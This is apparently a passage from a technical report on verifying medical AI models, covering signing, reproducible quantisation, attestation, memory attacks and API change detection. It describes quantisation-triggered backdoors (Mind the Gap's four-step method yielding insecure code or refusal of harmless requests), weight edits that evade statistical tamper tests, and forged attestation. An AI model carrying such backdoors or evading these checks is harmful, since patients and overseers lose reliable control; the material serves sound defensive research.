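| Docker Hub | Container images (packaged applications) | Provides a dedicated tool | 100% |
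| Maven Central | Java packages | Requires signatures | 68.5% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Had reduced its emphasis on signing | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | No policy | 20.2% |

The last column does not show how many packages had a signature. The Hugging Face figure also predates OMS and concerns a different kind of signature. Users there signed commits, and a repository could contain both signed and unsigned ones, so a valid signature on one commit didn't mean that the publisher had signed the whole model.

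Nearly all packages on Maven were signed because Maven required it, and Docker Hub's signing tool produced signatures that worked. News of cyberattacks had no measurable effect on the number or quality of signatures.

Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that maintainers who had signed a package once usually continued. Shittu and colleagues found much less persistence among the 71,694 GitHub users they studied. About 89% had at least one signed commit, but mostly because GitHub had signed it for them. Of those who had made commits outside the website, only 5.94% had ever signed one themselves, and 42% of these later went back to unsigned commits. A likely reason for the difference is that a team can build signing into its release process once, whereas a developer has to set it up again on every new computer. Model releases are more like packages in this respect, so signing models is probably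 easier than the low figures for commits suggest.

About one in eight of the signatures that developers made themselves failed GitHub's verification. In most of these cases, GitHub didn't have the matching public key. A model publisher can make the same mistake by signing a package without giving customers a reliable way to get the public key.

Some complaints about Sigstore matter less for medical models. Six of the 17 practitioners mentioned slow service or limits on the number of signatures, but a manufacturer that releases a few models a year is unlikely to reach those limits. Concerns about the public log could matter more, because only two practitioners had managed to set up a private service instead, and several complained about the instructions.

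One practitioner in the study of signing in general also said that customers rarely ask for signatures. Hospitals could change this by requiring signed packages in their purchasing contracts, as Maven requires signatures from anyone who publishes there. The contracts could also specify who signs, how the hospital gets the key, and how quickly the manufacturer must report a theft.

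## How can a model be checked after it has been converted or compressed?

A model's original signature no longer matches after quantisation, conversion or further training, so the hospital can't use the research team's signature to check the weights the manufacturer converted. Spoczynski and Melara add that different organisations often carry out these steps, so a single signature can't account for all of them.

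The manufacturer can sign the converted file. The signature proves where the file came from, but not that it is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what an honest conversion of the named source would produce. A dishonest converter can add a backdoor and still give the file a valid signature. Volunteers do most of the conversion of open language models, so usually no signature links the file people run to the weights the developer signed.

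Someone who doubts a conversion can repeat it and compare the results. Many software projects already do this with *reproducible builds*, in which an independent party compiles the published source code and checks that the result matches the released program byte for byte. In continuous tests, over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, pass this check. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) investigated whether the same method works for quantised language models.

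### What a quantiser does to the weights

The popular k-quant formats for GGUF files divide the weights into small blocks. The file stores one scale for each block and a short whole-number code for each weight, and software approximates each weight by multiplying its code by the block's scale. Some formats also store an offset for each block.

Take an invented block with the four weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.44 and 0.68:

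| Scale | Codes | Recovered weights | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1, −3, 4, 7 | 0.10, −0.30, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.0025 |
| 0.11 | 1, −3, 4, 6 | 0.11, −0.33, 0.44, 0.66 | 0.0009 |

The quantiser tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error, here 0.11. Changing the scale can also change the codes, as it does for the last weight.

The quantiser can treat some errors as more important than others, based on an *importance matrix*, or imatrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text. The result depends on the source weights, the imatrix, the format chosen for each part of the model, and the exact build of the quantising program.

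### What publishers record

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They examined one file from each, preferably in the four-bit format Q4_K_M, and looked for four things:

- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantising program
- the imatrix, if the publisher used one
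- the build environment, such as the compiler, the type of processor and the floating-point settings

None of the 198 repositories recorded enough to satisfy this protocol. For 148 of them (74.7%), the source weights and any imatrix were obtainable, and only the record of the program and its environment was missing. That figure is an upper limit because it treats the source weights as obtainable if the named base model is public. For a fine-tuned model, the base is the parent model, not the weights that the publisher quantised. The number falls to 111 if the repository itself must supply full-precision weights.

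The result was zero partly because the GGUF file format has no standard field for the program version or the build environment, so no publisher could have passed on the file's metadata alone. Publishers could have put these details in the model card, the description that accompanies a model. Liu and Tsai searched all 198 cards and found 19 that named the release of llama.cpp, the program that usually makes these files. No card listed the compiler, processor type or floating-point setting used to build the program.

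### Rebuilding eight files

It may still be possible to rebuild a file when a record is missing. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. They compared the tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold the weights, but not the metadata, because the quantiser writes local file paths into it.

With only the information on the model card, they could rebuild one file of the eight. They then supplied two missing settings. One was the format of each tensor. The label "Q4_K_M" refers to a standard mix of formats, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. These choices are visible in the finished file, though not on the card. The other was a compiler setting for floating-point arithmetic. Processors of the x86 type, from Intel and AMD, and of the Arm type, which Apple uses, gave different results:

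| File | Card alone | Both settings, x86 | Both settings, Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q4_K_M | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q4_K_M | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q4_K_M | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q8_0 | No | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q8_0 | No | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q8_0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **1 of 8** | **7 of 8** | **5 of 8** |

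The file that failed everywhere came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts the quantiser to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the one the publisher had used. The two extra failures on Arm were harmless. They occurred because the two types of processor had stored different codes for blocks of zeros in one tensor.

The same approach worked on x86 for two files of a Granite model and for all 23 formats in which the publisher had released the smallest Qwen3.5 model. But all these files came from the same publisher, so the trial doesn't show what share of the 198 anyone could rebuild. Liu and Tsai conclude only that a verifier willing to guess the environment could rebuild at least three. The finding of zero probably reflects poor record-keeping.

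The imatrix was another obstacle. Liu and Tsai recomputed it for the smallest model using the same weights, sample text and stated software release. None of its 186 entries exactly matched the published values, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. When they quantised the model with their own imatrix, 141 of the 335 tensors came out different. Publishers therefore need to release the imatrix itself and its hash, not just a link to the sample text.

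### Why honest results differ

Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, and compilers differ in when they round. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, a program can round the product and then the sum. Many processors can also do both operations in one step, a *fused multiply-add*, and round only once.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. Real computers keep many more digits, but when two scales are almost equally good, a tiny difference can change which one the quantiser picks. The new scale then changes the recovered value of every non-zero weight in the block.

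Liu and Tsai quantised the same 1.5-billion-weight model on an x86 and an Arm machine with the compilers' default settings. The results differed in three of four formats. With fused operations turned off, all four matched. The setting had almost no effect on quality, as the model's perplexity on ordinary text went from 10.744 to 10.750, a change too small to distinguish from chance. An outside developer had already reported the problem and proposed turning fused operations off by default in llama.cpp, but the project had not adopted the proposal by September 2026.

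### Can a verifier tell rounding from tampering?

A verifier who can't reproduce the build environment will get a file that differs from the published one even if the publisher is honest. Liu and Tsai tested whether the size of the differences could reveal tampering.

In the 1.5-billion-weight model's Q4_K_M file, rounding changed about 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a stored code by one step typically changed the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much. The researchers therefore built three tests. Two measured the share of weights that changed by more than 0.1 standard deviations, one within each tensor and the other across the whole model. The third measured the largest single change.

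These tests worked fairly well against random tampering. A verifier who knew which two environments to compare could detect one-step changes to 0.02% of the weights in a tensor. A verifier who had to allow for all five pairs of environments in the study could reliably detect tampering only if it changed at least about 0.2% of the weights. In that second case, an attacker could hide about two million random changes among the model's 1.1 billion four-bit weights.

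A more careful attacker could do better:

- **Choosing weights with small steps.** In some blocks, a one-step change moves a weight very little. An attacker who altered only these weights could change 4.7 million of them without failing any of the tests. The changes are so small that they may not be of much use to the attacker.
- **Changing every scale slightly.** Increasing all the scales by 0.5% passed all three tests but raised perplexity by only 0.29%. An increase of 2% ruined the model, and the tests caught it.
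- **Targeting one word.** A language model scores each possible next token using that token's own row of weights. Liu and Tsai made small changes to a single row and got the model to continue "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of the tests noticed. The method worked for two of three prompts, so one row is not always enough.

The last attack is the most worrying because it changes a particular answer, which is presumably what an attacker wants. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilding over statistical tests. If every untampered rebuild gives the same bytes, even one altered weight produces a different hash.

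### Checking a random sample

A verifier could rebuild only a random sample of blocks, which would take less computation than rebuilding them all but would only detect tampering in the sampled blocks. The publisher would commit to every block with a Merkle tree, and the verifier would pick some blocks at random, quantise them again and check that they match.

Suppose a file has *N* blocks, an attacker has altered *m* of them, and the verifier checks *k* different blocks at random. The probability of finding at least one altered block is

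*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the probability that all *k* blocks are untouched.

If 1,000 of 1,000,000 blocks have been altered, each check has a probability of about 0.999 of landing on an unaltered block. The probability that 2,995 checks all miss the altered blocks is about 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, or 5%, so about 2,995 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block.

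If the attacker has altered only one block, the formula reduces to *P* = *k*/*N*. The verifier must then check 950,000 blocks, nearly the whole file, for the same 95% chance.

Sampling is weakest against small, precise edits. One backdoor in the study by Wang and colleagues required changing only six weights, which could all lie in a few blocks. Sampling may also save little work in practice. If the developer signed the source weights with one ordinary hash, the verifier has to download all of them to confirm that the sampled parts are genuine. For a model with seven billion weights, that is about 14 gigabytes.

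### Models that become harmful when quantised

Even an exact rebuild can't protect users if the source model was designed to turn harmful when someone quantises it. This is possible because many different weights quantise to the same value. If a quantiser rounds to whole numbers, for example, 2.6 and 3.4 both become 3. An attacker can therefore change the full-precision model considerably without changing the quantised one.

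Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to show this for the k-quant formats. Their attack has four steps:

1. Train a model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, estimate a range within which it will probably keep the same code.
3. Train the model to behave well again, but keep every weight within its range.
4. Publish the full-precision model and wait for someone to quantise it.

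The second step is difficult because the scale of a block depends on all its weights. The researchers fixed the weights that matter most for the scales and let each of the others move only between its original value and the value the quantised file would give it. This left about 75% to 82% of the weights free to change, which was enough.

For Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, an attack on the Q4_K_M format had these results:

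| Measure | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

Each row describes a separate attack. In the first, the full-precision model wrote safer code than the original, so it would have looked like an improvement in a security test. A single model could also misbehave in nine formats, although the effect was weaker in some.

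The person who quantises such a model can be honest. If Liu and Tsai rebuilt the file from the same source, they would get the same bytes, and every hash and signature would match. Rebuilding would not reveal the problem, which is in the source, because it only shows that the file was converted faithfully.

The attack doesn't always work. Against GPTQ, another quantisation method, it still made a smaller model write much less secure code, but the McDonald's version almost completely failed. Liu and Tsai ran the published program on a model with half a billion weights and didn't get a working attack, though they call the run preliminary.

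Later, *AGENTQ* (2026) applied this kind of attack to AI agents, and *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) described a version that needs only a disguised adapter, a small file of extra weights that users add to a trusted model. Image models are vulnerable too. According to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), an earlier attack used rounding to make a model misclassify chosen images. The lung-nodule detector could therefore pass every test in the research environment and start missing nodules only after the manufacturer had compressed it.

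The most direct defence is to test the quantised model, since that is the one people will use. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) assumes an attacker who relies on security tests being run at full precision and users quantising the model afterwards. Testing the quantised file removes that advantage, but testers can still miss a fault that looks like an ordinary weakness of a small model.

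Egashira and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weights before quantising them, so that some weights fall outside the ranges the attacker planned. The right amount of noise restored the original level of code security, but that amount was ten times larger for one model than for another, and too much noise made the model worse. *ReQOR* (2026) instead uses the internal activity of the full-precision model, which still behaves well, as a reference for repairing the quantised one. Both methods change the quantised file, so anyone rebuilding it later needs an exact record of the repair.

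### Provenance records compared

A signature cannot express all of a quantised model's history. Several formats record this history, mostly as attestations, which are signed statements about how someone made or obtained a file.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for software in general, includes a record of how an organisation brought in a component from outside. The record gives the component's source, version and hash. From the second of three levels, it must also report the results of an integrity check and a check of the publisher's signature. At the third level, it must state whether the publisher supplied a record of how it built the component, but "unavailable" is an acceptable answer. A hospital could therefore hold a complete SLSA record for a GGUF file that nobody can trace to its source weights.

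The in-toto framework links the steps of a process by having a project's owner specify who should carry out each step and in what order. Users can then check the signed statements against this plan. A *machine-learning bill of materials* lists what went into a product. The version from CycloneDX, a standard for such lists, names the models and datasets.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a system that creates a signed record each time someone transforms a model. A verifier could then detect steps that were missing, out of order or carried out by an unauthorised party. Secure hardware protects the process while it runs. The system assumes that the services keeping the records are trustworthy. The paper tests it on fine-tuning two language models, not on quantisation.

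*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not an adopted standard, proposes linking a quantised file to its source through the hashes of both files and of the quantising program. It would also record how much quantisation changed each layer's weights, so that users could reject a file with unusually large errors.

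That error check would probably not stop the attack in *Mind the Gap*. The attacker's second round of training moves weights towards their quantised values, so the errors tend to shrink. Liu and Tsai's edit to a single word could also stay below the check's limit.

For someone who wants to verify a quantised model, the records compare as follows:

| Record | What it ties together | What it leaves open |
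|---|---|---|
| SLSA, record of an outside component | The component, its source and the checks on arrival | How the publisher made it, if the publisher supplies no record |
| in-toto | The steps, who carried them out and their order | Which quantisation settings to include |
| CycloneDX bill of materials | A product and its listed models and datasets | The imatrix and the build environment |
| Atlas | Each transformation and the system that carried it out | Whether the source was harmless |
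| Sharif's draft | Source, quantised file, program and errors per layer | The imatrix, and how to recreate the program on another machine |
| Liu and Tsai's proposal | Source, format of each tensor, imatrix, build environment, tokenizer and template | Whether the source and the imatrix were harmless |

Liu and Tsai's proposal comes closest to what a verifier needs. The converter would sign the complete list of inputs, and independent parties would rebuild the file and publish their results in a public log. Users could then rely on those results without repeating the work. SLSA's record for builds has general fields that could hold the same information, so a new format may not be necessary, but someone would need to make those fields compulsory for quantised models.

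### Conversions that change answers by accident

Converting a model can change its answers even when no one has tampered with it. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and one text classifier for use in other software, including ONNX Runtime. He compared each converted model's decisions with the original's, using 7,854 images for the image classifiers and 1,938 sentences for the text classifier.

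The 34 conversions that strictly kept full precision changed no decisions, which is good evidence that changing the format need not do harm. Default settings can still cause small changes. NVIDIA's TensorRT used less precise arithmetic by default, which changed up to nine decisions per model.

Compression to eight bits had much larger effects:

| Image model and software | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Decisions changed |
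|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ONNX Runtime | −0.15 | 4.07% |
| ResNet-50, LiteRT | −0.42 | 2.42% |
| DeiT tiny, LiteRT | −0.06 | 3.65% |
| EfficientNet B0, TensorRT | −84.25 | 98.13% |

Any accuracy test would catch the failure in the last row. The changes in the first row are harder to notice because the compressed ResNet-50 made 114 new mistakes but corrected 102 old ones, so its accuracy hardly changed. In a hospital, those corrections would not help the 114 patients affected by the new mistakes. The images that Rane used to calibrate the compression also affected the model's decisions. Two ONNX Runtime versions of ResNet-50, calibrated with different sets of 256 images, disagreed on 3.44% of decisions.

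Some errors come from the surrounding software. One LiteRT method returns whole-number codes instead of ordinary scores, so a program that reads them as scores would compare the wrong numbers with its threshold. Rane also cites a 2024 survey of ONNX converter failures, about a third of which produced a model that ran but gave incorrect results.

When a compressed model kept its accuracy, most of the decisions that changed were on images where the original model's top two answers were nearly tied. Rane therefore proposes testing each converted model on the 200 examples where those two answers were closest. This test flagged all 40 versions of the image models that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, and none of the 27 that changed no decisions. A random set of 200 examples also caught 95% of the 40, so the advantage in detection is modest. But the close examples give a clearer signal. The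 LiteRT version of ResNet-50 changed 51 of those decisions, compared with 10 in the random set.

Rane's images showed everyday subjects in only 20 categories, so the percentages may not apply to CT scans. The method is easy to adapt, though. The manufacturer could collect scans on which the original detector gives a box a score close to the threshold, run them through both versions, and examine every box that appears or disappears. But these scans would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

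## How can anyone tell that the model now running is the approved one?

A signature check covers the files on disk, but the software analyses each scan with a copy of the model in memory. An administrator could check the folder containing release 4 of the lung-nodule detector and then start release 3 from another folder. Someone could also change the weights in memory after the model has loaded, and the files would still match the manifest. In both cases the radiologist would see boxes on the scan as usual.

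A hospital that uses a language model over the internet doesn't have the model's files to check. It sees only the answers, so it has to trust the provider about which model produced them.

### Remote attestation

With *remote attestation*, a chip in the server signs a statement about which software the server has started, and a computer elsewhere checks it. Trzupek, in *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, applies this to an MRI scanner that runs a diagnostic model. Trzupek is an executive at DigiCert, which sells such checks, and his slides explain the design without measuring how well it works. On the hospital's server, the process would look like this:

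1. The server measures its own start-up. Each program hashes the next one before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that loads the model. That program hashes the model package. A security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM) combines all the hashes in a register.
2. A verifier, perhaps a service run by the manufacturer, sends the server a fresh random number.
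3. The TPM signs the register's value together with the random number, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the chip's certificate. It then compares the value with the one recorded when the server was in a known good state.
5. If everything matches, a key service releases the key that decrypts the weights. Otherwise the weights stay encrypted and the model can't start.

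The register starts at *r*₀ = 0, and each new hash *hᵢ* changes it to *rᵢ* = *H*(*rᵢ*₋₁, *hᵢ*). Software can add a hash to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. If the administrator starts release 3 instead of release 4, the release's hash is different, and so is the final value. To hide this, the administrator would have to find other inputs that lead to the expected value, which is as hard as breaking the hash function.

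The random number stops the administrator from recording a good report and sending it again later. The administrator could still pass the challenge to a second machine that does run release 4. To prevent this, the signed report has to be tied to the connection the hospital is using. Trzupek's demonstration does this by putting the measured values into the certificate that identifies the server.

Even then, the report covers only what the server started. An administrator with full rights can change the running model's memory without affecting the register. The report also doesn't cover the model unless the loading program hashes the package and then loads that same copy.

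Keeping the expected values up to date takes work, because a routine update to the operating system changes the result. According to Trzupek, the expected values for model weights, unlike those for firmware, also have no standard format yet.

Trzupek warns that shutting down a scanner's model after a failed check could create a new danger if a patient is being examined. He proposes checking at start-up and between procedures, with a safe fallback if the check fails. For older devices that have no TPM, he suggests imitating one in software or deriving a key from a certificate installed at the factory. An imitation TPM is only as trustworthy as the machine it runs on, and the certificate method proves only the state of the files.

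### Trusted execution environments and GPUs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect the running model from the administrator as well. The processor encrypts a protected area of memory and keeps out other software, including the operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, while Intel's older SGX protects part of a program. The processor can sign an attestation report for the protected area.

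A large model runs mainly on the GPU, so the GPU needs protection too. NVIDIA calls its form of this protection Confidential Computing. The GPU supplies its own attestation report, and data travels encrypted between it and the protected virtual machine. The verifier must therefore check two reports and confirm that both come from the same computer.

Encrypting this traffic takes time. The slowdown should be smaller for a language model that stays in GPU memory and exchanges short texts than for a detector that receives a large CT scan for every patient, so the hospital would need to measure it with its own scans. Spoczynski and Melara expect Intel's TDX Connect to provide a direct secure channel between the virtual machine and the GPU. That channel would also close the gap between checking a model on the CPU and loading it onto the GPU.

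### Attacks on trusted execution environments

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot:

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Read encrypted memory and extract an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirect, corrupt or replay encrypted memory under SGX and SEV-SNP |
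| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extract the key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from a program under SEV-SNP |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An attacker who knows what some encrypted values look like can build a dictionary and recognise them later. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel chose this encryption for its servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory. The earlier version for PCs protected only 512 megabytes.

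With the extracted Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any attestation report they liked, on any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection, by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from a different machine as their own. An operator could use the same method to make it appear that release 4 is running when release 3 actually is.

In Battering RAM, the interposer behaves normally during start-up and passes the checks, then starts redirecting memory addresses when the attacker flips a switch. According to the WireTap team, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), WireTap mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity. The distinction matters little to a hospital that wants to know what is running, because an attacker with a stolen attestation key can lie about integrity too.

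All three attacks require someone to open the server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel and takes about three minutes. A remote intruder can't open the server, but a hospital's own IT staff may have both physical and kernel access. Attestation is therefore weaker evidence for a manufacturer that distrusts the hospital than for a hospital that rents a server in a well-guarded data centre.

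Intel and AMD both replied that they do not promise protection against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fixes for TEE.fail. Intel says an integrity mode on its newer server processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail worked on fifth-generation Xeon processors, which offer that mode. SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix Battering RAM.

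The companies' position is reasonable for a locked data centre, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from individual processors known to be in a secure place. Intel similarly says owners can use platform certificates to show which machines they control.

Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on SEV-SNP in which a malicious cloud host interferes with how the processor routes memory during start-up. The host can then read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports. The researchers report that the attack worked every time. Restricting physical access to the server would not prevent it, because the attacker is the cloud provider.

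### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also use the *Rowhammer* effect to change a model in memory without permission to write to it. A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electrical charge. If a program repeatedly reads one row of the chip, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip bits there from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They could flip eight bits across four sections of memory. In their scenario, the attacker shares the GPU with the victim, can run programs on it with ordinary user rights, and gets the victim's weights placed in a vulnerable part of memory.

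Flipping a single bit reduced accuracy by 56% to 80% across five image models, including DenseNet161. The weights were 16-bit numbers, with five bits for the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. Flipping the lowest bit of the same number would change it only to about 0.5005.

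Radiologists would probably notice such a large loss of accuracy. Earlier researchers also used Rowhammer to plant backdoors by flipping bits, but GPUHammer demonstrated only the loss of accuracy. With so few vulnerable bits, an attacker would have little choice over which weight to change.

Later attacks found many more. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, read the rows next to the target much more often than the decoy rows that distract the memory's built-in defence. Their comparison, with error correction turned off, shows how much this helped:

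| Attack | GPU | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

The four earlier figures come from their respective papers, so the conditions may differ. GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge went beyond corrupting a model by altering the tables that control memory access and gaining control of the whole system. An attacker with that control can rewrite any weight directly.

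NVIDIA's main advice is to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which GPUHammer assumes is off. On these cards, ECC appears to add one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. It corrects one flipped bit in each group and detects two, but it can mistake three flipped bits for a different error and produce a wrong value.

ECC stopped all the attacks that came before GPUThor. In tests on four GPU models without ECC, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips in the same group. With ECC on, GPUThor crashed the A6000 about once an hour, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. The researchers also gained control of the system despite ECC, partly because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects a double flip, long enough for a program to use the corrupted data.

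ECC is still worth using, because it corrects the single bit flips that GPUHammer relied on, while taking up only about 6% of the memory and slowing the GPU somewhat. The GPU also counts corrected errors, so staff could treat a sudden rise as a warning. The most direct protection is not to share the GPU with strangers. These experiments used cards with GDDR6 memory. Large data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use another type, so the results don't show how vulnerable they are.

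Software can catch changes that ECC misses by periodically rehashing the weights in GPU memory and comparing the hash with the approved value. If it does this every ten minutes, a changed weight can affect scans for up to ten minutes. Hashing a model as small as the lung-nodule detector takes less than a second, so the hospital could check after every scan and release the scan's result only if the weights still match. Rehashing the weights doesn't cover the surrounding program or its settings, and an attacker who controls the machine can make the checking program report success.

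### Testing a model by asking it questions

Users of an online model can compare its answers with those of a known copy, since they can't hash its memory. The comparison has to be statistical because language models usually choose words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question don't prove that the model has changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the service. They count how many tokens two answers to the same prompt have in common, position by position, and calculate

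*D* = *S*(trusted, trusted) + *S*(service, service) − 2 *S*(trusted, service)

where *S* is the average number of matches between two answers from the groups named. Suppose answers of 50 tokens match in 20 places on average within each group but only 14 across the groups. Then *D* = 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. If the service runs the same model, *D* should be close to zero. To judge whether 12 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and see how often chance alone gives such a value.

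With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. In summer 2024, the researchers tested commercial services that offered four Llama models, and 11 of 31 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar.

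A provider that compresses a model to save money may not intend to deceive anyone. But the hospital may have approved the full-precision version, and some services differed more from the published weights than an entirely different model would have.

Some services return *log probabilities* along with the text. These show, on a logarithmic scale, the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and compared the average log probabilities between two periods. Ten queries in each period were enough for one test.

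They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. On small changes to five models, their method scored 0.915 at about a thousandth of the cost of Model Equality Testing, which scored 0.670. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log probabilities the method needs.

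In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which the model's top two tokens are almost tied. A model gives each possible token a score *z*, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. The probability of a token is proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*). If two tokens have equal scores, the model picks each about half the time. If a change to the weights raises one score by 0.01 and *T* is 0.001, that token becomes about 22,000 (*e*¹⁰) times as likely as the other, so the model now gives practically the same answer every time.

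Rane's test of converted image models relied on the same sensitivity, using the 200 closest decisions. The tester finds suitable prompts for a language model by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those whose answers differ between tries.

Each later check uses five of these prompts with three queries each, 15 queries in all. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to output either of two tokens will output the same one all three times in a quarter of cases, which looks like a change. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

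The method reached an AUC of 0.9 on nine models, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At the same cost, the best other method that used only the answers reached 0.61. For the smallest change in the fine-tuning tests, a single training step, the method still reached 0.87.

Both teams then monitored live services:

| Method | Services monitored | Period | Suspected changes |
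|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 189 | Over four months | 37, on 29 services |
| Nearly tied tokens | 53 | 23 days | 8 services |

Most of these changes remain unexplained. Two of the providers contacted about the first set declined to give details, and two others didn't reply. One change in the second set happened because the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a different one with 14 billion, which it had announced in its public changelog. A hospital that didn't read the changelog would have been using a model it had never tested.

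These tests react to any lasting change in the answers, including new hardware or a different hidden instruction, and they don't identify the cause. They also miss some changes:

- *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, was hard for every method in the 2025 study to detect. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.
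- A backdoor can leave the test answers unchanged unless a query happens to contain the trigger.
- A provider could recognise the test queries and send only those to the original model. Varied prompts that look like ordinary questions make this harder, but they cost more.
- Some services can't be tested in this way. Only 78% of 131 services had at least one nearly tied prompt among those tried, and two hid the first tokens that the model produced.

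If the hospital takes its baseline measurements from the service itself, later checks can show that the model has changed since then, but not that it was the approved one to begin with.

### Proving each answer

A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* lets a provider prove, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular answer. The provider first publishes a commitment *c* to the weights *W*, a short value that, like a hash, ties the provider to those weights. For an input *x*, it returns the answer *y* and a proof *π*. The hospital runs a checking program on *c*, *x*, *y* and *π*. If *y* didn't come from the committed model, the provider has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

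Such a check can be much faster than running the model. Suppose, for example, that a provider claims that *AB* = *C* for three 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Computing *AB* in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a list *r* of random numbers and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes about 50 million. If *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Real proof systems need further steps because the verifier doesn't see the weights and the model also performs operations other than multiplication.

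Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a published proof system, on Llama 2 with seven billion weights. It took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. The proof was only 183 kilobytes.

Newer systems are faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports these times for an input of 512 tokens:

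| Model size (weights) | Proving time |
|---|---|
| 0.125 billion | 15.7 seconds |
| 1 to 2 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| 13 billion | 130.6 seconds |

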